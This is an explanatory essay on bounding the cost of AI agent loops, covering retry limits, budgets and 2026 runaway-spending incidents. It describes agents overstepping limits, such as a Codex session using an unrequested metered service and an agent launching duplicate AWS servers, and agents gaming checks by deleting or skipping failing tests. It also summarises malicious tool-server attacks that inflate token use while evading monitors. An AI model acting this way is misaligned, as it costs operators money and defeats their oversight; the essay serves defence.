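A strict check also stops useful work. In the repair loop above, each round has a 0.5 chance of fixing a test, so the chance of fixing all 12 without an unproductive round is 0.5¹², or 1 in 4,096. Without the check, the same loop would finish in at most 30 rounds on average.

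Arimbur's results show the same drawback with real models. Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 28 programs that initially failed, and 12 of those repairs came only after an earlier repair had failed. Stopping when a repair didn't make the whole program pass would have lost all 12. Counting passing tests might have saved some of them, but even that count can miss progress, because reorganising a program often breaks several tests before it fixes any.

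Allowing several unproductive tries before stopping gives the agent a better chance of fixing every test. Suppose the scaffold restores the best version after each unproductive try and stops after five in a row. The pair (failing tests, tries left) then decreases lexicographically, because the tries are refilled only when the number of failing tests falls. Starting from 12 failing tests, the loop makes at most 12 × 5 = 60 tries. If each try has an independent 0.5 chance of fixing one test, the loop fixes all 12 tests 68% of the time. With a limit of ten unproductive tries, that rises to 99%, and the maximum is 120 tries. If the agent is stuck, the higher limit only adds five wasted tries.

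Restarting may work better than retrying with the same history. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters solved 6 to 7 percentage points fewer problems when they saw their own failed program than when they started afresh. The difference had disappeared by 7 billion parameters, so larger models may not share this weakness. A scaffold that restarts also needs a limit on restarts. With three restarts from the original code, the strict check allows at most 4 × 12 = 48 passes.

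### Lowering the number without making progress

The scaffold counts failing tests, but the agent can often change the tests being counted. If the agent can edit the test files, it can delete all 12 failing tests, and the count drops to 0 in one round. The halting proof still holds, but the loop stops sooner than it would have if the agent had fixed the code, and then reports that all tests pass. Marking the tests as skipped has the same effect if the scaffold counts only failures.

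The difficulty score that a model reported before delegating had the same weakness, but a test count is easier to protect. The scaffold can keep the tests where the agent can't edit them, restore them before every run, and treat a missing or skipped test as a failure. The agent could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Even without that trick, weak tests may accept a shallow edit that leaves the fault in place.

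*Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (Le, Yadavally et al., 2026) measures progress with tests that the repairing model never sees. A second model sees the tests and writes hints at one of six levels of detail. The lowest level describes only a symptom, such as an output that is too large, and the highest suggests how to change the code. The benchmark also checks whether each repair breaks something that used to work, which a falling count of failing tests can hide. If an edit fixes three tests and breaks two, the count falls by one and the strict check lets the loop continue.

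Hidden tests make it much harder to tailor code to particular test inputs, but useful hints have to reveal something about those tests. A scaffold that used this method to control a loop would need another set of tests that no hint draws on, and would run it once, after the loop stops.

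## Attacks that raise costs without breaking the limit

A halting proof that assumes the worst reply at every step also gives a maximum cost, and runs usually cost far less when nobody is attacking. An attacker can try to waste the operator's money by pushing runs towards that maximum. These runs still end within the limit and often return the right answer, unlike the accidental unbounded loops in published code.

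### A malicious tool server

Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a server describes its tools to the model in text and returns their results. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who runs such a server and controls only its text. The attacker can't change the model, the scaffold or the user's request, and must wait for the agent to call the tool for a legitimate task. The server then prompts the model to make a series of further calls, each with a long message, before it returns the correct result.

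Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 464 questions from two collections of tool-use tasks, ToolBench and BFCL. The table gives average output tokens per question for the highest multiple, the lowest, and one in between:

| Model and test | Normal | Under attack | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 |

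The other three models were Qwen-3-32B, GLM-4.5-Air and a DeepSeek version of Llama. The 658-fold increase came from Mistral Large, whose attacked runs were the cheapest in the experiment. The ratio is so high because the model normally needs only 87 tokens per question. At the earlier example price of $0.03 per thousand output tokens, the attack raised its average cost per question from about a quarter of a cent to $1.72.

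The attack counted as successful only if it prolonged the work and the final answer was still correct. It succeeded in 76% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and test. Without the attack, the models answered 84% to 100% of questions correctly. For each model and test, the attack's success rate was 2 to 19 percentage points below this accuracy. That gap includes both wrong answers and runs that the attack failed to prolong, so it doesn't show how often the attack caused a wrong answer.

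Monitoring did little to detect the attack. One filter looked for text to which a language model assigns low probability, but the attack's text scored within the range of ordinary tool descriptions. When asked to check its own behaviour, the model flagged under 3% of attacked runs. Two safety models that read the whole exchange also flagged under 3%, because they look for harmful content and these runs contained none. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that malicious tool servers raised token use by up to 142 times, again without any single step that looked abnormal.

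The attack also slows work for the operator's other users. An unrelated job on the same hardware ran at about half its normal speed during the attack. However, all of these experiments used a simulator with placeholder tool results, tasks that needed only one tool, and models from 2024 and 2025.

### The gap between normal cost and worst case

The attack leaves the halting proof intact, because a step counter falls on every pass whatever the replies and tool results contain.

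An attack may finish before the counter reaches its limit. Zhou and colleagues gave a rival attack six tool calls to match their own, which suggests that theirs needed only about six. Current frameworks allow 10, 12 or 20 model calls by default, so none of these limits would have stopped it. Each reply could have at most 16,384 tokens, so six replies could total at most 98,304. The attacked runs averaged between 57,255 and 90,298 tokens, or 58% to 92% of that maximum.

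When Zhou and colleagues added tighter limits on tokens and tool calls, usage stayed within them, but the attack still worked on most models and used as much of the allowance as it could. They conclude that such limits "cap amplification" without detecting or preventing the abuse.

A typical agent with 20 turns and a 200,000-token window has a proven maximum of 4 million input tokens, as calculated earlier. If a normal task sends 30,000, an attacker could multiply the cost by up to 133 within that limit. At $0.01 per thousand tokens, that would raise the bill from $0.30 to $40.

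An attacker can make a run send about half the maximum number of tokens without any conspicuous step. If the prompt grows evenly from 2,000 to 200,000 tokens over 20 calls, the run sends 20 × 101,000 = 2.02 million tokens. Each step adds only about 10,400 tokens, the length of a long web page or a medium-sized source file.

Newer models also seem vulnerable to these attacks. In *OverServe*, Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8. They raised one agent's tool calls from 5 to 200, the most it was allowed, while it still passed every check on the original task.

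### Shortcuts and recovery in a deployed agent

Dong, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tried a similar attack outside a simulator. They installed a malicious skill (a package of instructions and code) in the personal agent OpenClaw, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro with real billing. The user asked for the latest BBC headline.

| Run | Total tokens | Multiple of normal | Headline delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
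| Normal skill | 28,000 | 1 | yes |
| Attack, mild setting | 125,000 | 4.5 | yes |
| Attack, medium setting | 190,000 | 6.8 | yes |
| Attack, strong setting | 249,000 | 8.9 | no |

The multiples here come from dividing the published totals. Dong and colleagues report a multiple of about 6 for the mild setting, which doesn't match their totals. They describe one run per setting, so the figures are rough.

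These multiples are much lower than 658, but Zhou and colleagues counted only the model's output, which was tiny in normal runs, while Dong and colleagues counted everything in the session. A normal OpenClaw request already uses 28,000 tokens, so adding the same number of tokens gives a smaller multiple.

In the medium run, the skill demanded long, tedious text, and the deployed agent made mistakes when it tried to write it. On the third attempt, the agent wrote a one-line program to produce the text, which cut its output from roughly 1,000 tokens per call to about 30. Agents in the earlier simulator couldn't do this because they could call only the malicious tool. Shell access therefore made the attack cheaper for the victim, though the run still cost almost seven times the normal amount.

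The same freedom made the strong setting more expensive. The model decided the skill was faulty and abandoned it, then tried the normal skill, searched the web, killed stuck processes and tried again. It worked for over 11 minutes and never delivered the headline, while the medium run finished in under two minutes. An attacker who only wants to waste money may waste more by making a tool fail than by keeping it working.

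A limit on calls to one suspicious tool would not have covered most of this recovery, because the agent used other tools for it. The run needs a single counter that also covers recovery, like the repair budget Bhardwaj and colleagues set for a whole workflow.

### Paying for the same tool result again

Because a tool loop resends its history, the operator pays for a tool result on every later call. If a 10,000-token result arrives after the first of 20 calls, the remaining 19 calls each include it, adding 190,000 input tokens in total. The same result after the nineteenth call would add only 10,000.

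Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, measured how far a malicious tool can exploit this. In 243 sessions with six model families, the highest ratio of a session's total input to the input of its first call was 14,293, for Mistral Large. Honest sessions also resend their history, and their median ratio was between 1 and 55, depending on the model, so 14,293 is not the increase over a normal run.

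The median cost of the 69 attacked sessions with a listed price was $0.72, and the highest was $3.40. That is 136 times the cost of the most expensive of the nine honest sessions, which was $0.025. Nine sessions is a small sample, and longer honest tasks would narrow the difference.

Some models often stopped by themselves. Llama-3.3-70B ended all nine sessions of the simplest attack within two turns. Under another version of the attack, its median session sent no more input than the first call, but one session sent 2,437 times as much. Stopping early lowers the average loss but not the maximum.

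Shortening old tool results lowers the maximum cost. Zhang and colleagues compared three methods on two model providers: keeping old results, deleting them, and replacing them with short lists of facts, which ordinary code produced without another model call. Keeping them cost 21% to 36% more on average than either alternative. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with fact lists succeeded 10 times on one provider and 11 on the other, while agents whose old results were deleted succeeded only twice on each. The code has to recognise which facts matter, though, which is probably harder for a web page or an error log than for the structured records in these tests.

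### Limits set from honest runs

If the gap comes from limits that are much higher than normal use, an operator can measure normal use and set the limits just above it. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence based on this idea for customer-service agents. The operator's program, called the Host, divides each task into a fixed plan of subtasks and gives each subtask one token budget. Retrying, replanning or renaming a subtask doesn't give it another.

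The budgets come from runs without an attacker, collected separately for each model and type of task. For every training task, the method takes the subtask that needed the most tokens, then finds the 95th percentile of these values. It adds a margin based on how far tasks left out of the calculation exceeded the percentile. With D for the resulting estimate and q for the most that a subtask's first model call could use, the budget is

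B = 1.02 × max(D, q), rounded up.

The Host freezes the estimate and all other settings before deployment, so nothing an attacker sends later can raise them.

Some details of the method are unclear. The rule treats an unfinished training task as exceeding the percentile by an infinite amount, so it gives a budget for banking tasks only if at least 57 of the 58 training tasks were completed. Yet the agents succeeded on only about half of the banking test tasks. Chen and colleagues don't explain this, but they may have repeated training runs until they had complete ones. The published rule gives no budget for the smallest task type, which has three training tasks, but they report results for that type.

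The budgets are trustworthy because the Host stores the record of spending where the agent can't change it, and a Gateway inside the Host holds the passwords for every model and tool, so no call can bypass it. To decide whether a subtask is complete, the Host checks the business's own records, such as whether an order was changed, and ignores what the model or tool reports. All this assumes that nobody has compromised the Host or its records and that the model provider counts tokens correctly. It also assumes that no malicious tool was connected when the operator collected the training runs, because that tool's inflated costs would become part of the budget.

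Before each model call, the Gateway reserves enough tokens for the prompt and the longest permitted reply. Afterwards it charges the actual use and returns the rest. This avoids the overshoot of a budget that the scaffold checks only after each call. If H is the limit for the whole run, then at every moment

H = spent + reserved + held by subtasks + unallocated + set aside for recovery.

Tokens can move between the last four accounts, but only a completed call moves them to the first, and nothing moves them back. The unspent total therefore falls with every model call and serves as a ranking function. Tool calls may use no tokens, so each run also has limits of 400 tool calls and 35 minutes.

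The whole run shares a recovery budget of 10% of H and at most three recovery attempts. When a subtask exceeds its budget or stops making progress, the Host can restart it with a clean history that leaves out the suspicious content. A tight budget without recovery would have stopped the attacks mainly by cutting off the agents' work. Under attack, the defended agents succeeded on 21% to 31% of tasks without recovery, compared with 55% to 64% with it.

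### What the defence saved and cost

Chen and colleagues compared their system with an agent that had the same plan of subtasks but no budgets. With Qwen3.8-Flash and no attack, both used about 180,000 tokens per task. The table gives the results at the highest intensity of each attack:

| Attack | Tokens, no defence | Tokens, defended | Reduction | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large tool results | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower with the defence |
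| Extra text that stays in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% without, 43% with |
| False error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% without, 48% with |

The reductions look uneven partly because the attacks differed in strength. The defence removed about 96% of the extra tokens caused by large tool results, 65% of those caused by added text and 30% of those caused by false errors.

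The strongest attack raised the undefended agent's token use only about fivefold, roughly as much as the mild attack on OpenClaw. The attacks also had fixed sizes. Nobody tested an attacker who learns the budgets and stays just below them, which might be possible after observing many runs. The limit H would still hold, but Chen and colleagues don't publish its values, so readers can't compare the guaranteed maximum with the normal 180,000 tokens.

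On honest tasks, the defence had little effect on success or token use overall. With Qwen, success stayed at 76% and token use rose by 0.2%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, success rose from 83% to 86% and token use fell by 1.4%. Qwen's success fell by 5 points on retail tasks and 3 on telecom tasks, and its token use on telecom tasks rose by 9%. But there were only 39 retail and 45 telecom test tasks, so the drops in success amount to two tasks and one task.

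Both agents had the plan, so the experiment doesn't measure the effort of writing it. Someone has to list the subtasks in advance and write a test for when each is complete. This is feasible for changing a flight, but "find out why the login page is slow" has no fixed list of subtasks and no record that shows when the cause has been found.

### Choosing between a tight limit and a loose one

An operator without such a plan has to pick a limit for tasks of very different lengths. Suppose that 90% of honest tasks need 30,000 input tokens, 9% need 300,000 and 1% need 2 million:

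| Limit | Honest tasks cut off | Limit compared with a common task |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 10% | 2 times |
| 400,000 | 1% | 13 times |
| 4,000,000 | none | 133 times |

No row is good on both counts, because the longest honest tasks look much like attacks if the scaffold sees only their total cost.

In one setting, Zhang and colleagues allowed only five consecutive turns with tool calls. This limit stopped all 60 honest workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn. It wasn't needed against their 41 recorded attacks, because a limit on prompt size caught one and a check for sudden growth in the prompt caught the other 40. When they applied the step limit only if the history was growing suspiciously, it stopped none of the 60 workflows, but they had designed the new rule on those same workflows, so it might do worse on others.

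A growth check can miss an attacker who adds text slowly. Zhang and colleagues constructed runs that stayed below the check's threshold, and their fixed limits ended each one at a cost of no more than $0.105. Combining the two seems sensible because the growth check ends crude attacks early and a fixed limit bounds the rest.

They also tested a budget that grows as the task advances. It starts at $0.10 and rises to $0.13 after seven of ten milestones and to $0.16 after all ten, which leaves money for the final answer. The host verifies each milestone, so the model or a tool can't raise the budget just by claiming progress. The pair (milestones left, money left) decreases lexicographically, and total spending stays near $0.16. Agents with this budget completed 22 of 24 honest tasks, compared with 13 under a fixed $0.10.

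This comparison overstates the benefit of the growing budget. A fixed limit of $0.16 would also have let all 22 of those runs finish. The growing budget's advantage is that it stops a run with no verified progress at $0.10, but the experiment included no attacks, so it didn't test this. The order of the runs also affected the results. The fixed budget succeeded 4 times out of 12 when it went first and 9 times out of 12 when it went second, probably because prompt caching had made the later runs cheaper.

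Setting a separate limit for each type of task narrows the gap further, provided that the attacker can't choose the type. If the scaffold classifies the user's request before any tool result arrives, a malicious server can't influence the choice. This doesn't help against the attacker in *OverServe*, who is a customer of the service and writes the request.

A per-run limit also doesn't restrict the number of runs. If 1,000 tasks a day call the same malicious server, a maximum of $40 per task allows a loss of $40,000 a day, compared with a normal bill of $300. The operator can add a daily limit of, say, $600, but the attacker could then exhaust it with 15 runs, and every legitimate task after that would wait until the next day.

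## Costly runaway incidents and the assumptions that failed

A cost bound covers only the loops, charges and accounts that its author included. In four incidents from 2026, agents ran up bills through a retry path, a refilled wallet, a second payment route and a group of rented servers, any of which the author of a bound could easily have left out. The published reports don't mention a halting proof for any of these agents, but each incident violated an assumption that such a proof would have needed.

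Incident reports show that a failure can happen, but not how often. People write about a $50,000 bill but rarely about a loop that wasted $3 or the many runs that ended normally. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection by the security vendor Cyera, lists 188 cases of agents causing damage without an attacker. These cases cover many kinds of damage, and calculating a rate would require the number of agents in use. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, cites a survey in which 68% of US companies had at least some AI projects go over budget in the past year. Heavy ordinary use can also break a budget, so this isn't the share of companies with a runaway agent.

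### A retry path without a limit

The largest bill, $50,000, came from an agent at a global financial-services firm. Mandiant, Google's security company, reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (September 2026). Churchill (2026), whose company runs its own agents, summarises it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* but gives neither the firm's name nor the date of the incident. Pogorelec (2026) covers the same report in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

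The firm used the agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. When the agent encountered a corrupted null value, the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted live business transactions.

That averages about $3.33 per call and more than four calls per second. A loop that waited two seconds for each reply would have made only 1,800 calls in an hour and cost $6,000. Churchill describes each attempt as a burst of calls, which would explain the speed. It also means that a cap on attempts limits the cost only if the number of calls per attempt is also capped.

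The false assumption was that every path back to a paid call lowers a counter. Churchill calls the loop "unconstrained", so either the agent had no step cap or the cap didn't cover the retries. Unlimited retries were also the most common pattern among the failures that Hou and colleagues confirmed in published code.

The firm would have lost little by setting a low cap on retries. Retrying helps with a temporary fault, such as a busy server, but a corrupted value stays corrupted on the next attempt. The agent could succeed only by finding a different correction, and three attempts would probably have shown whether it could. Churchill recommends that an agent stop at an error it can't resolve and pass the record to a person.

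Capping the attempts per record might not be enough for a larger fault. If 10,000 records were corrupted and the scaffold allowed three attempts for each, the agent could make 30,000 attempts, which at one call per attempt would cost $100,000, twice the actual bill. The whole run needs its own counter, like the shared repair budget that Bhardwaj and colleagues use for workflows.

Churchill also proposes a limit on the rate of calls and imagines the agent stopping at its two-hundredth call. But if the limit only makes the agent wait for the next hour, 200 calls an hour still allow 4,800 calls a day, which would cost $16,000. Ending the run would then require a limit on the total.

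Neither kind of limit would have protected the ledger. The agent could write directly to the firm's billing databases, so even 30 calls might have included 30 harmful changes. Churchill suggests that such an agent should only propose corrections, which a person or a second check would apply.

### A budget that refills itself

On 22 August 2026, Lichtenberg reported on a smaller bill at Maxio, a software company in Atlanta. Its chief executive, Branden Jenkins, checked his usage dashboard and found that a weekend of coding with Claude had cost $1,000. He had paid from a token wallet that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out.

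The money in the wallet would be a ranking function if every pass cost at least some minimum amount and the wallet were never refilled. The false assumption was that the balance would never go back up. The refill returns it from zero to $1,000, so the same sequence can repeat forever. Jenkins lost relatively little because he happened to look at the dashboard. The wallet had no maximum of its own, and the next limit was presumably the one on his card.

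Limiting the number of refills restores the bound. The pair (refills left, money left) decreases lexicographically, because a refill raises the second number only by lowering the first. A wallet that starts with $1,000 and allows three refills can pay out at most $4,000. A person could also approve each refill, as Jenkins's staff have to do when they reach their limits. The total then depends on how many refills the person approves, but the agent can't spend more than $1,000 without another approval.

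Jenkins was working with the agent from his phone, not running a fully unattended loop, and he told Lichtenberg that he kept encouraging it until the project had gone somewhere he didn't want. In a chat like this, each message from the user can start a new run with a fresh step cap. If each run can make up to 20 model calls and the user sends 30 messages, the session can make 600 calls without any run exceeding its cap. A session budget has to carry over between messages.

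After the incident, Jenkins tried to make each step cheaper by sending simple tasks to cheaper models and using a tool that forces the model to reply in short, blunt sentences. He estimated that the tool cuts token use by 70%. If that estimate is right, $1,000 lasts a little over three times as long. The wallet then refills as before, so the saving slows the spending but doesn't limit the total.

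### Spending outside the scaffold

*My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum by the Codex user dev112 (2026), describes an agent whose work continued outside its own loop. Ten sessions running on a subscription were analysing a large batch of images and videos, each with instructions to keep working until its part was complete. According to dev112, when one session reached its usage limit, it continued through a separate service that charges for every token, which nobody had asked it to use.

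The billing records show 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens on 19 July 2026, costing about $453, or 24 cents per request. A second model provider also charged for work by the same session, but the post gives no figure because dev112 could not separate those charges from the account's legitimate traffic.

The order of events is less certain than the post suggests. dev112's line references place the message about the usage limit at the end of the session's transcript, after the entries about metered requests, so the agent may have started using the metered service before its subscription ran out. In that case, the subscription limit didn't trigger the spending, though it still failed to contain it.

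The false assumption was that all spending passes through the scaffold. The subscription allowance worked as a ranking function for the session, which stopped when the allowance ran out. But the metered requests came from separate programs that the session had started, so they didn't reduce the allowance. Codex's request log contained none of them either, and dev112 discovered the charges on the billing dashboard. A spending counter in the scaffold would have missed the whole $453.

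In Gasarch's terms, the relation R left out some steps the system could take. A scaffold that offers only a search tool and a calculator allows few kinds of steps. A general shell tool allows far more, because a single call can start a program that makes thousands of paid requests and keeps running after the call returns. A cost proof for an agent with such a tool must cover those programs or show that they cannot spend money.

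Instructions can make this kind of spending less likely. dev112's brief prohibited one other service but didn't mention metered ones. After years with another coding agent that always asked before spending money, dev112 had assumed that Codex would too. dev112's new briefs tell the agent not to use paid services and to stop when it reaches a usage limit. dev112 believes these instructions would have prevented the incident, but a worst-case proof can't assume that the model will obey them.

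Another forum member suggested that Codex should ask for approval before it switches from subscription to metered use, and that each approval should cover only a fixed amount. dev112 replied that the charges never went through the part of Codex that could have asked. Limiting them would have required restricting the credentials themselves, either by setting a budget for each key at the provider or by keeping paid keys where the agent can't read them.

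### Costs that outlast the loop

A rented server keeps costing money until someone shuts it down, even if the agent that rented it stops making model calls. In May 2026, an agent rented servers to scan DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise running internet infrastructure, and the agent's operator received a bill for $6,531.30. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), by DN42 participant Lan Tian, and InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describe the incident.

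On 9 May, the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it so it could index the network. It said its user had set a deadline for the following week, when its key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, would expire. According to InfoQ, the agent had full access to the AWS account. It decided that scanning the network required five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, along with other cloud services. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole setup.

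The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. InfoQ reports a community estimate that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

Some DN42 participants also deliberately made the agent's work harder. Lan Tian's post mentions wasting the agent's AWS traffic and trying to trap it with "tarpits", so participants may have added to the operator's bill.

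A proof that the agent's loop halts would not have bounded this bill. It could limit how many times the agent launches something, but each server's cost also depends on how long it runs:

cost = price per hour × hours until someone deletes the server.

Suppose an agent makes 20 model calls in ten minutes, launches five servers at $2 an hour each, and stops. If nobody deletes the servers for 30 days, they cost 5 × $2 × 720 = $7,200. The loop halted within its cap, but nearly all of the spending came afterwards. InfoQ doesn't report whether charges continued after the DN42 operator shut the agent down, but stopping an agent's loop doesn't automatically delete the servers it has rented.

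An expiring key doesn't solve the problem either. After the key expires, the agent can't use it to launch more servers, but existing servers keep running without it. The agent may also lose the access it needs to delete them.

The missing bound is a limit on each server's lifetime. If the cloud account deletes every server after six hours, the five servers in the example cost at most 5 × 2 × 6 = $60. The scaffold shouldn't be solely responsible for deleting them, because it might crash first. If the agent can extend a server's lifetime, the number of extensions needs a limit too, for the same reason a wallet's refills do. Charges for network traffic depend on how much data the servers send, so they need a separate cap.

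A single tool call that applies a template can launch five servers or fifty, so a cap on tool calls doesn't limit the number of servers. Limiting the servers requires counting them in the cloud account.

### Where a limit can sit

A limit can restrict only the spending that passes through the place where it is enforced. The scaffold is the most convenient place because it can count every step of its own loop. A model gateway, a server that relays requests to model providers, can enforce one limit on several agents at once. Limits can also apply to credentials or the cloud account.

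| Where the limit sits | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | steps in the agent's loop, including retries | separate programs, servers already running |
| Model gateway | model calls sent through it | model calls sent by another route, rented servers |
| Credentials | actions beyond a key's permissions or budget | charges through other keys |
| Cloud account | forbidden or excessive use of cloud services | charges from other companies |

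A limit in the scaffold could have stopped the ledger agent's retries, provided that the scaffold made all the paid calls. It would not have covered the charges from the Codex session, because those arose in other programs. Jenkins needed a limit on refills at the account that held his wallet, and the DN42 agent needed a limit on the cloud account.

Kelly, writing for the vendor Waxell, explains that a model gateway would not have limited the DN42 bill, because it counts only calls to model providers and the agent launched its servers through tool calls to AWS. Even under a strict limit on model spending, an agent might use a few cents' worth of tokens to request a server that costs hundreds of dollars.

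A gateway also has to be the only route to the models, as it is in Chen and colleagues' system. If the agent has a key that works without the gateway, the limit covers only the calls the agent sends through the gateway.

InfoQ describes another case in which no limit in an agent's code could have helped, because the attackers never ran the agent's loop. They took access keys from a server belonging to a three-person agency and used them to run Claude models through AWS. The agency's bill was normally $10 to $15 a month, but it received a charge of $14,000 in a single day. Its own chatbot used a cheap model, but the keys allowed access to every model the service offered. A key that permitted only the cheap model would have reduced the damage, though it would still have needed its own spending limit.

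For agents with access to a cloud account, InfoQ recommends a separate account for each workload and rules that block expensive server types. The agent must not be able to change those rules. The DN42 agent had full access to the account, so it might have been able to raise a limit that the operator had set there.

Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant whom InfoQ quotes, argues that an agent limited to small servers "caps its own damage". This is true only if the number of servers is also limited. A thousand servers at five cents an hour cost $1,200 a day. The DN42 agent had already duplicated its setup several times, so if large servers had been banned, it might well have launched many small ones.

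When an agent can charge several accounts, the maximum total is the sum of their separate limits. A scaffold budget of $100, a metered account with a limit of $50 and a cloud account with a limit of $60 allow $210 altogether. The sum is a bound only if the list of accounts is complete. In the Codex incident, the user knew about the subscription but hadn't counted either metered service as something the agent might use.

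### Alerts, delayed limits and checks before each call

A limit in the right place doesn't help much if it acts too late. An alert only notifies a person that spending has reached some amount. A delayed limit stops spending automatically, but uses old data. A check before each call blocks any call that could take the total over the limit.

In *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, a post on Google's developer forum, a student describes setting an alert at £5 before training a model overnight and receiving a bill for £11,550 the next day. No agent was involved. The alert couldn't prevent the charge because someone had to be awake to stop the training.

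The Codex user had set a $600 monthly spending limit for the whole organisation, with alerts at 80% and 100%, which looked like a stronger control. The month's bill came to $812.47. Three automatic card payments totalling $329.25 went through during the incident. The user concluded that the limit had worked as a notification and recommends treating such settings as alarms. A limit that stopped spending at $600 would have saved $212.47, but it would also have blocked the organisation's legitimate use for the rest of the month.

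AWS can take automatic action when spending passes a budget, but InfoQ reports that its billing data can be up to 24 hours old. If an agent spends r dollars per hour and the data is D hours old, a limit of B dollars may allow

B + rD

before it acts. The ledger agent shows how much the delay matters. If it spent $50,000 evenly over an hour, a $100 limit would have had these effects:

| Control | Spending before the agent stops |
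|---|---|
| Immediate alert, and a person stops the agent 20 minutes later | $16,767 |
| Automatic limit with data 24 hours old | $50,000, the whole run |
| Automatic limit with data 5 minutes old | $4,267 |
| Check before each call | $100 |

At $3.33 per call, the last control would have stopped the agent after 30 calls. The delayed limits guarantee a maximum only if something else limits r. With day-old data, an agent capped at ten calls a minute could still have spent $2,000 an hour, reaching $48,100 before a $100 limit took effect.

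According to InfoQ, AWS logs the launch of a server within minutes, but the charge may take a day to appear. If the DN42 bill built up evenly over 24 hours, it grew by about $272 an hour, so an operator who received an alert about the launch and shut everything down within 15 minutes would have paid around $68. An alert still depends on someone responding, whereas a permission rule can block the launch automatically.

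A check before each call requires an upper limit on what the call could cost. For a model call, that is the price of the prompt plus the longest permitted reply, which Chen and colleagues' Gateway reserves in advance. For a server, it is the hourly price multiplied by the longest time the server may run. If the server has no maximum lifetime, no finite reservation is certain to cover it, so a system enforcing a strict budget has to refuse the launch.
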